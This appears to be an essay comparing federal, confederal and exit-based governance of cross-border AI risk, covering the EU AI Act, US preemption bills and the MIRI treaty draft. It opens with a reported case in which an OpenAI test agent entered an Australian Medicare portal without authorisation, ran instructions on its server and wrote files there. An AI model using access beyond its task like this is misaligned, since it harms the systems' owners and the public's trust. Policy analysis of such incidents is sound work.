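# Federal, Confederal and Exit-Based Governance of Cross-Border AI Risk

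## What crosses borders, and three ways to govern it

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People elsewhere use these models and may be harmed by them, but have no vote over the rules that govern the companies. Economists use "spillover" or "externality" to mean a harm or benefit that one jurisdiction's choices create for people outside it. A jurisdiction here means any government with its own power to make rules, such as California or Australia.

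Governments have three broad ways to deal with spillovers from AI. In a federal arrangement, they create a common authority whose rules apply directly to developers. In a confederal arrangement, they remain sovereign and bind themselves by agreement. In an exit-based arrangement, each government sets its own rules and relies on the freedom to join, leave or move to keep the others in check. The choice depends mostly on how large the spillovers are, whether governments keep promises that nobody can enforce, and how a right to leave affects the members who stay.

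### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, was testing an AI agent on a question about medical spending. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. This one was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, and failed. It then retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this sequence and draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Some reports give the date as 18 June, which it still was in California.

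OpenAI later described the method in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

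There is some doubt about whether this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived code from the site and found that it sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login, so the agent may simply have gone where the portal directed it. He also suggested that the files it supposedly wrote to the server were chart images of the kind the portal produced on every request. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, which describes a test file and a server running the agent's instructions. Both accounts agree that the guest entrance needed no login, but when Martin wrote, neither side had released the agent's logs. He also reported that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had found that agents it linked to OpenAI used real attack techniques on other websites in May and June while fetching ordinary data. So even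 if the agent did not hack the Medicare portal, that would reveal little about how these agents behave in general.

No one has shown that anybody lost money or medical privacy. The incident harmed Services Australia, which had to investigate and repair a portal, and damaged public trust in an institution that Australians value. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. The California legislature and the US Congress have more direct power than any other legislature over how OpenAI trains, tests and contains an unreleased model, but Australians don't elect either of them.

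OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past runs that followed an earlier break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a US technology firm. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email sent at 2.42 am to an address that takes security tips from the public. Australia was responsible for some of the delay, because Services Australia did not notice the email until the next afternoon and nine days passed before the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator knew. Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect it.

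OpenAI has so far faced few consequences beyond its own apologies and promises. The company apologised on 29 September and offered a task force with independent Australian members and support for the country's cyber defences, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon backed mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said that the company had been trying to find a standard for its "voluntary actions", which suggests that the rules in force left much to its discretion. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response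 to Australia government hacks* adds that OpenAI had by then notified the state of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a planned regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents rapidly. Ministers are also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Dedicated legislation is due in 2027. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation into the June breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*,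 a version of the story from the aggregator Head Topics.

Such a law can probably reach a laboratory in California only as far as the company wants something in Australia. OpenAI and its American rival Anthropic have partnerships in what would be some of the country's largest data centres, which still need government clearance, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). But the US government has already denounced Australian plans for online user safety as "censorship", and the Australian government has to weigh that before it fines an American company. The Australian government does not seem to regard national law as enough. The *Terms of Reference* with which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) opened the rapid review mentions Australian work towards common global standards for reporting safety incidents.

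### How the effects travel

The Medicare breach was an accident abroad, the simplest kind of AI spillover. Deliberate misuse can also cross borders, as when someone in one country uses a model from a second against a target in a third. In both cases, one can in principle trace the harm from the victim to the developer, although in the Medicare breach the developer had to do the tracing. The developer's home country also has its own reasons to act. OpenAI's agents broke into an American company, and Transluce found traces of the agents it studied at the University of New Mexico's digital library. A US rule written only to protect Americans would also have protected some Australians. The spillover problem is the remaining harm, which a home government leaves alone because it falls on foreigners.

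The model can also cross the border. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. A thief can copy the weights, or the developer can publish them. After that, the developer's home regulator has little control over how the model is used. A decision to publish under one country's law is therefore made for every other country too. Similarly, every country's protection against theft depends on the least secure holder of a copy.

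Competitive pressure can cross borders without any transfer of files or network connection. If one government lets its companies skip months of safety testing, companies elsewhere face pressure to do the same, and their governments face pressure to allow it. The evidence from this autumn is mixed. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI had held back a version of its Astra model after it failed safety evaluations, and counted this among several steps by leading laboratories to strengthen safeguards. At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would have reported a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Companies evidently also compete for a reputation for safety, at least under parliamentary scrutiny. It is less clear that they would continue if a rival under laxer rules began to take their customers.

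Companies can also move. A developer that dislikes one country's rules can put its headquarters, researchers or next data centre in another, and the country it leaves loses jobs and tax revenue while its people remain exposed to the model over the internet. Often the threat of leaving will be enough to weaken the rules. Australia wants AI investment, but it also wants data centres to supply their own energy and limit their water use, and it has refused to let AI companies train on Australian content without paying. Each demand makes other sites a little more attractive, and a government that knows this may ask for less than its voters would like.

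The worst case is catastrophic loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody can regain it. The Medicare agent was nowhere near this, since its run ended and OpenAI could reconstruct it afterwards. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is. It poses a distinct governance problem because it would harm the developer's own country along with everyone else, and there might be nobody left who could pay damages. An offence like the one Australia is considering relies on companies fearing a later penalty, but rules against this risk have to take effect before the model runs.

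Benefits also cross borders. In October, security researchers outside Australia used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language, and Australian agencies took several government websites down and patched them. The patches protected Australians, but they depended on tools and people that the Australian government did not govern. A strict rule in California could therefore also hurt outsiders by delaying defensive tools or medical research that would have benefited them. An Australian who could vote on California's law would not necessarily choose the strictest law available. Economists who study federalism weigh spillovers against the gains from letting places differ.

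The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes no policy recommendations, but its findings support both sides of the argument over international coordination. It notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model once its weights are published, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. This favours coordination, because one country's ban on a model fails if another country allows its release. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early on thin evidence may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Entrenchment is a greater danger with a treaty than with a national law, because dozens of governments must agree to correct a mistake.

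### Three arrangements and four questions

Four questions separate the arrangements: whom the rules bind, who decides and by what vote, who enforces, and who may leave.

| | Federal | Confederal | Exit-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom do the rules bind? | Developers, directly | Governments, which apply the rules to their own developers | Developers that operate in a jurisdiction or choose its law |
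| Who decides? | A common legislature or agency, usually by majority | The member governments, usually by consensus, with each free to refuse new duties | Each jurisdiction alone, by its own procedures |
| Who enforces? | The common authority, through its own inspectors and courts | Each government at home; common bodies depend on members' consent | Each jurisdiction at home; the loss of firms, residents or partners disciplines the rule-makers |
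| Who may leave? | No member at will | Any government, usually after a notice period | Any government or firm |

Nuclear regulation in the United States is an example of federal governance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members decide by majority, licenses each reactor, sends its own inspectors and can fine the operator. A state may turn down a new plant on economic grounds, but it cannot license one that the commission has refused or withdraw from the commission's authority.

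The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is confederal. Each government passes laws for its own producers, and the treaty itself places no duty on chemical companies. Amendments bind only the governments that ratify them, and after an initial period a member can leave on one year's notice. Published drafts of an AI treaty mostly follow this pattern.

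American company law is an example of an exit-based arrangement. A business can incorporate in Delaware without having an office there, and Delaware's law then governs the relations between its directors and shareholders. If it later prefers another state's law, it can reincorporate there, as the carmaker Tesla did in Texas in 2024. Each state legislature writes its own rules, and a state with unpopular rules loses fees. Shareholders, whom these rules mainly affect, can vote on the move and sell their shares, whereas Services Australia had no comparable choice about the agent that reached its server.

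Almost all real systems mix these forms. European Union laws, including the AI Act, can apply directly to companies, as federal law does, yet a member state may leave the Union. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can tighten the timetable for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new timetable binds the governments that voted against it. The United States forbids its states to leave but lets companies choose among state laws. The labels therefore fit individual rules better than whole countries or treaties, and rules within the same system can have different labels.

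### Four kinds of leaving

Writers use "exit" for at least four different acts. Withdrawal is a member's lawful or declared departure from an agreement or union, as when the United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020. The departing government keeps its territory and people and is released from its obligations. Secession is the departure of a territory and its people from a state, as when South Sudan left Sudan in 2011. Secession is a far larger undertaking than withdrawal because the new state has to establish its own government and settle which of the old state's treaties still apply to it. Most constitutions give no region the right to secede on its own.

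An opt-out exempts a member from one rule but leaves it bound by the others. Denmark, for example, belongs to the European Union but keeps its own currency. When a company or person relocates, no government's membership changes.

These differences have practical consequences for AI. A country that withdraws from an agreement keeps its developers and data centres, and can let them do what the agreement forbade, either immediately or after the notice period. A region that secedes takes the computing hardware on its territory. Opting out of a single rule can be as serious as withdrawing if that rule is the limit on training. A developer can move its staff and model weights to a country outside the agreement while its former host government still complies with the agreement. A government that leaves to escape a neighbour's risky choices gains little protection, because a model run by the neighbour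 can still reach computers in the departing government's territory.

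## The case for a federal authority over AI developers

A government that fears a neighbour's AI models can ask the neighbour to restrain them, but it has no power of its own over the companies that make them. Supporters of a federal arrangement want a common authority that has this power. Their central argument dates from 1787, when Alexander Hamilton was trying to persuade New Yorkers to adopt the United States Constitution in place of the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that then joined the thirteen American states.

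### Law that acts on persons

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could decide how many soldiers and how much money the union needed, but it had to request them from the state governments, which often sent too little. In *Federalist No. 15*, Hamilton blamed this on the union's design. He wrote that its "great and radical vice" was that Congress made laws for governments instead of for individuals.

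Hamilton argued that a law without a penalty for disobedience is only advice. A union can use courts to punish individuals, but it needs an army to make a disobedient state comply. A union that legislates for states must therefore either tolerate disobedience or go to war with its own members. Hamilton also expected governments to break their word more readily than individuals do, because people who act as a group share the blame and each feels little of it. He accepted that treaties between independent nations could be useful for limited purposes, but thought them only as reliable as the good faith of the parties.

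Suppose the United States had promised Australia by treaty to keep American AI agents out of foreign government servers. After the Medicare breach, Australia would have had a complaint against the US government, which could have apologised and done nothing more. A common authority of the kind Hamilton wanted could have ordered OpenAI to hand over the agent's logs, fined the company and stopped the tests. Direct enforcement may even suit AI better than it suited eighteenth-century taxes, because only a few companies train frontier models and an inspector can find their offices and data centres.

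But a court order works only if officers can enforce it where the developer operates. A world authority's officers would have to enter data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia, and if the host government turned them away, the authority would again be dealing with a state instead of a developer. The US Constitution solved this problem by giving the new federal government its own courts and marshals in every state. An authority over AI developers needs a similar local presence, which is why the working examples come from unions that already have one.

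Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, draws on the same history in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* to argue that Congress alone should govern how American companies develop frontier models. He reads the founders as giving the national government sole charge of matters on which the country's stability depends. He includes frontier AI among them because it could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. He adds that states do not gain authority over such a matter when Congress is silent on it.

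Frazier's best argument is that a state's rules on AI development would bind Americans elsewhere, who can't vote out the legislators who made them. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against the sale of pork from animals kept in tight confinement. Farmers in other states could comply by building separate pens for the Californian market. Frazier argues that an AI company can't do the equivalent, because training a second model for California would take several months and cost an enormous amount. The company would instead train one model to California's rules and sell it everywhere. Frazier would let states regulate how people use AI within their borders and leave the regulation of development to Congress.

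This is the Australians' complaint about the Medicare breach, applied within the United States. It is strong against a state law that would change the model itself, such as a ban on certain training data, but much weaker against a law that requires a company to publish a safety plan or report an incident, because the company can comply without training a second model. The state frontier laws now in dispute mostly impose publishing and reporting requirements like these.

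Frazier's argument also differs from Hamilton's. California's laws already act on persons, since the state can take OpenAI to court, so Hamilton's reasoning favours both California and Congress over a treaty but gives no reason to prefer Congress to California. For that, Frazier needs the claim about spillovers and consent, which also applies outside the United States. A federal law would give voters in Wyoming a say over OpenAI, but Australians would still have none.

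The legal part of his case is also open to dispute. In *Federalism & Algorithms*, Rubenstein, a constitutional scholar at Washburn University, answers that federal law can displace state law but the absence of federal law cannot, and that the Constitution does not require regulation to be efficient. Rubenstein sees no national agreement on the aims of AI policy. Until there is one, he prefers a system in which no single institution controls the outcome.

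There is more agreement about catastrophic risk. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah and a prominent opponent of broad preemption, said at a debate in Washington on 1 December that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wanted states to keep authority over subjects such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

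### The European Commission as regulator

The European Union has gone furthest in applying Hamilton's principle to AI. Its 2024 AI Act gives the European Commission, the Union's executive, exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission does this through its AI Office, which deals with companies directly, without relying on member governments.

The rules apply once a company places a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. A company based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative there. The company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

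The Act places heavier duties on companies whose models have what it calls systemic risk. It presumes this risk when training has used more than 10^25 calculations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The company then has to test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

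A company can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored them. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents. If the documents are not enough, it can examine the model, appoint outside experts to do so and ask for access to the source code. It can then require the company to comply or to reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company can avoid such an order by offering commitments that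 the Commission makes binding. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that breaks its duties intentionally or negligently, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores an order. The limit is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15 per cent of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the company will not pay, the Commission still relies on member states' authorities and courts to collect the money.

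The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under Article 101 in the first four months. A fine that soon would have been surprising, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. A similar delay would be a serious weakness in AI, where a company may have replaced the model by the time it is fined. For now, the Commission probably influences developers more through the code of practice and the prospect of penalties than through actual penalties.

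Member states keep a good deal of power. Their own authorities supervise most AI systems built for particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, and national law sets the penalties. An authority that needs information about the underlying model can ask the Commission to use its powers. Members also keep responsibility for national security. But they can no longer add their own restrictions on developing or selling AI systems unless the Act allows it. The Act does let them keep or pass laws that give workers more protection.

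The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In the case that opened this comparison, OpenAI was testing an unreleased version when its agent reached the Medicare portal. If the agent had reached a French health portal, OpenAI could have argued that the incident lay outside the powers of the Commission, the most direct regulator of AI developers in the world. The code of practice does, however, ask its signatories to manage risks during development.

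### The American dispute over state laws

The US federal government could supervise developers as the Commission does, but Congress has not given it that job. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier safety laws. The dispute in Washington is over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

The first attempts to preempt state AI laws offered no federal safety rules in exchange. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. House Republicans then failed to attach a ban to the annual defence bill, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. Soon afterwards, on 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order set up a Justice Department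 task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund.

A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and no court seems to have struck one down because of this order. But pressure may have weakened a law in Colorado and stopped a bill in Utah. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law that relies on notices. In Utah, a White House office wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier safety bill, HB 286. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

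Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who trained as a computer engineer, said in MeriTalk's *Obernolte* that the federal government should "go first and define where the lanes are". On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use. In exchange, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and open their records to licensed auditors every six months. Violations would have carried penalties of up to $1 million a day. Both the limits on states and the duties on developers would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

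Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) listed the state laws at risk, based on a document from Trahan's office. California would have lost its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarks. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", a word the draft did not distinguish from preemption. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the main federal duties closely tracked the state laws. Developers would therefore have kept much the same duties, but the states would have lost the power to add to them.

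The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze and warning that technology companies would use it to challenge all kinds of state measures in court.

The sponsors then divided the package among several committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They introduced the frontier rules separately on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold, and places the heaviest duties on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These companies would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether they keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.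 The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. The model must also cause the harm in one of several ways, such as by escaping its developer's control.

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to Hamilton's idea. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer on receipt. In an emergency the Secretary could act without prior notice, but the provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. A company that defied an order could owe $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.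 Because the power covers internal use, it would apply to unreleased models like the Medicare agent, although that incident would not have come near the threshold of harm.

Under the preemption clause, Section 9(b), no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" might let a court spare laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors and control of their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also sue developers for federal penalties. The preemption is much narrower than the June freeze,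 but it is permanent because Section 9 has no expiry date.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would displace only state laws less protective than the federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on and that Trahan may go ahead without him. By early December her office had not released the full text. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the July version still in committee, and that version will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

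The elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, so the new version has better prospects than it would have had in June. It still needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws. At the debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, a privacy group, expected a comprehensive law within a year. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

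### One strict law under a ceiling and a floor

Fiefia's failed bill shows what is at stake in Trahan's change. HB 286 would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a Utah office within 15 days. Suppose that Utah passes it next year, and that Congress has by then passed a federal law that allows 30 days. (The figure of 30 is invented for the example.)

If the federal law is a ceiling, it voids Utah's 15-day deadline. A developer that reports to the federal government on day 29 has met its obligations to both governments, and Utah cannot require an earlier report even if its legislators think 29 days is dangerously slow. If the federal law is a floor, Utah's deadline stands, so the developer must report to Utah by day 15 and can send the federal government the same report that day. If Nevada passed a 60-day deadline, the federal 30-day deadline would override it under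 either system.

HB 286 also contained a duty to publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots. That duty would probably survive even the ceiling in H.R. 9925, which exempts laws that protect minors.

Companies object that a federal floor gives them little relief. If every state may go further, a developer still has to keep track of fifty legislatures and may have to meet the strictest deadline everywhere. Schruers argued that smaller businesses would bear the heaviest costs and might leave some states. His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would gain the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in tax revenue from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence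 of what a few reporting duties would cost the largest developers.

A floor also requires someone to decide which law is stricter, which is not always obvious. Utah might demand reports within 15 days but define an incident more narrowly than Congress does. A court would have to compare a faster rule with a broader one. A developer could avoid the problem by meeting both, which is easy for reports but harder for rules on training. If one state required a developer to remove certain data and another required it to keep the data for audits, no single model could satisfy both. Frazier's case for a uniform national rule is convincing for conflicts like this. For reports and safety plans, a floor keeps nearly all the benefits of federal power and gives up only some convenience.

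Support for a floor crosses party lines. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told Semafor that there should be a national base standard and that states should be free to exceed it.

### When the risks change

Critics of a ceiling worry most about risks that nobody has thought of yet. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the June draft would prevent state legislators from dealing with new harms from a fast-moving technology. In December, Fiefia said of the June draft's three-year provision, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His point applies more strongly to Section 9 of H.R. 9925, which would bind the states until Congress changed the law.

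The sponsors say they narrowed the clause in response. A press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cites Public Knowledge, a consumer group that criticised the June draft but now backs the bill because it leaves child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomes some of the changes but still objects to preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

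Supporters of the July bill also reply that a federal regulator can respond to a new danger faster than a state legislature. Under H.R. 9925, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the minimum content of safety plans at least once a year and could order an extra assessment at any time. The Secretary could stop a model with an emergency order that takes effect the day the developer receives it. HB 286, by contrast, died in one session, and Fiefia has to wait for the next to try again. If a model began to behave dangerously in March, most Americans would presumably prefer an official who could act that week.

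This is a good answer if the official wants to act. A federal ceiling makes every state depend on the Secretary of Commerce's judgement, and the White House that appoints the Secretary opposed Utah's modest reporting rule. With a federal floor, California could not order a national shutdown, but it could still demand information that Washington had not asked for and make the danger public.

H.R. 9925 also has two gaps that weaken the reply. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but may not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator would need a new act of Congress to reach them. The bill also bars states from requiring reports of incidents with any "AI model", while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. On a plain reading, a state could not require the maker of a smaller model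 to report a dangerous loss of control, and no federal duty would replace the state's. Congress could fix both gaps with a few words. Trahan's floor would fix the second by itself, since states could then require those reports.

### A regulator for the world

Australians would have no vote on an American AI law, however good it was. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) apply the argument from spillovers globally. They argue that national legislators have limited power over what their rules do abroad and limited interest in it. Where the effects of AI cross borders, separate national rules tend to conflict, which harms the companies and people subject to several of them. They hold that regulation can control such effects only if it reaches as far as the effects do.

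Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Goldsmith, a computer scientist, had earlier proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, where governments, companies and academics would discuss policy and set standards. By 2020 they were open to giving the task to an existing body, because the OECD, UNESCO and others had begun to work on AI. They wanted the organisation in place before national rules diverged.

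A body that only coordinates standards and advises governments is mostly confederal. The argument that rules should apply as widely as the spillovers they address is a reason for many countries to take part, but a treaty with enough members would also achieve that. Justifying direct power over developers also requires Hamilton's claim that governments won't reliably enforce the rules on their own companies.

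The United States proposed a world authority with that kind of power in the Baruch Plan of 1946. An international agency would have owned or managed the most dangerous nuclear activities, licensed the rest and sent its own inspectors. No country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. The country that leads in AI might face the same suspicion if it offered to share control on its own timetable.

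In their 2020 paper "Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?", Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew cautious conclusions from the history of other international regimes. They found that a central body has more political weight and saves governments the expense of attending many forums. If well designed, it can also stop countries from choosing whichever forum suits them. But central bodies tend to be slow and hard to reform, and strict rules make it harder to get countries to join. Trade talks suggest how much slower large memberships can be. The first round under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, with 23 governments, took about seven months in 1947. The Uruguay Round, with more than 100, ran from 1986 to 1994.

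Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could do good, but that a badly designed one might be worse than the existing patchwork if governments could not get rid of it. They expected the patchwork to last for the time being and recommended monitoring whether its parts began to coordinate. The American dispute supports their worry about design mistakes. The sponsors of one bill have proposed three different preemption clauses in under six months, which was possible because none had yet become law. The founders of a world regulator would have to make similar choices in its charter, which would be much harder to amend than a bill.

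## The case for agreements between sovereign states

The United States and China already have the local officers that a world regulator would need. American marshals can close a data centre in Texas, and Chinese police can close one in Inner Mongolia, without either country needing a new constitution. Supporters of a confederal arrangement want each government to use these powers on its own companies and let other governments check that it has.

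Treaties carried out through national law have worked for other industries. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that bound American chemical companies. After the country ratified the Montreal Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban substances that destroy ozone.

Supporters also doubt that states would accept anything stronger. No great power has offered to put its AI industry under foreign command, and a rival will probably sign only if it can block decisions that would hurt it. The United States and China would therefore need a veto to join, and an agreement without them would miss most frontier developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company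 would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect that the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, expects less from formal agreements. It argues that the two countries will make the most important decisions domestically, and that each will reduce risks for its own security whatever the other does. Talks would help by making systems safer in both countries and showing each government what precautions the other takes. Carnegie's argument about self-interest is plausible for loss of control, but less so for harms that fall mostly on foreigners, such as the Medicare breach. A promise to other governments could give the United States a reason to prevent those harms too.

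### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft of an agreement to stop governments and companies from building AI much smarter than people. The draft calls this artificial superintelligence and defines it as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI, a Californian nonprofit, expects such an AI to cause human extinction if it is built with present methods.

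The draft limits the number of calculations used to train a model. The team would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. A developer may use up to 10^22 calculations without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer needs approval and must accept monitoring. The draft prohibits training with more than 10^24, a limit that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 calculations.

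These limits are very strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the computing power at which European law presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the threshold in H.R. 9925, the American frontier bill. Most governments would therefore have to ban new models that their own laws do not yet treat as especially dangerous.

Under a second rule in the draft, any linked group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a site that the government has declared and that inspectors can visit. The draft measures capacity in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that can perform about 990 trillion calculations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups of chips and move them into declared sites, and would then update a register at least every 90 days.

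The two rules fit together because someone with a small undeclared cluster could soon train a model that should have been monitored, but could not quickly train a prohibited one. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 calculations a second, so they would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in about a week. They would have to run at full speed for two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24.

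An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus. It appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, reviews training plans and updates the technical rules. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, but the Council can recall him or her.

A developer that wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations must show the Technical Body its code and data and use only training methods from an approved list. It then needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company's training run in Texas, which is close to the direct power over developers that Hamilton wanted. The official would have this power only as long as the US government accepted the agreement and made the company obey.

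The rules differ in who can change them and how quickly. Fundamental changes require an amendment, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

| Rule | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| The three training limits, the 16-chip limit and the boundaries of restricted research | The Technical Body, unless the US or China vetoes the change | At once in an emergency, by order of the Director-General, but for only 30 days without the Council's approval |
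| The list of approved training methods | The Technical Body, subject to the same veto | No deadline and no emergency power |
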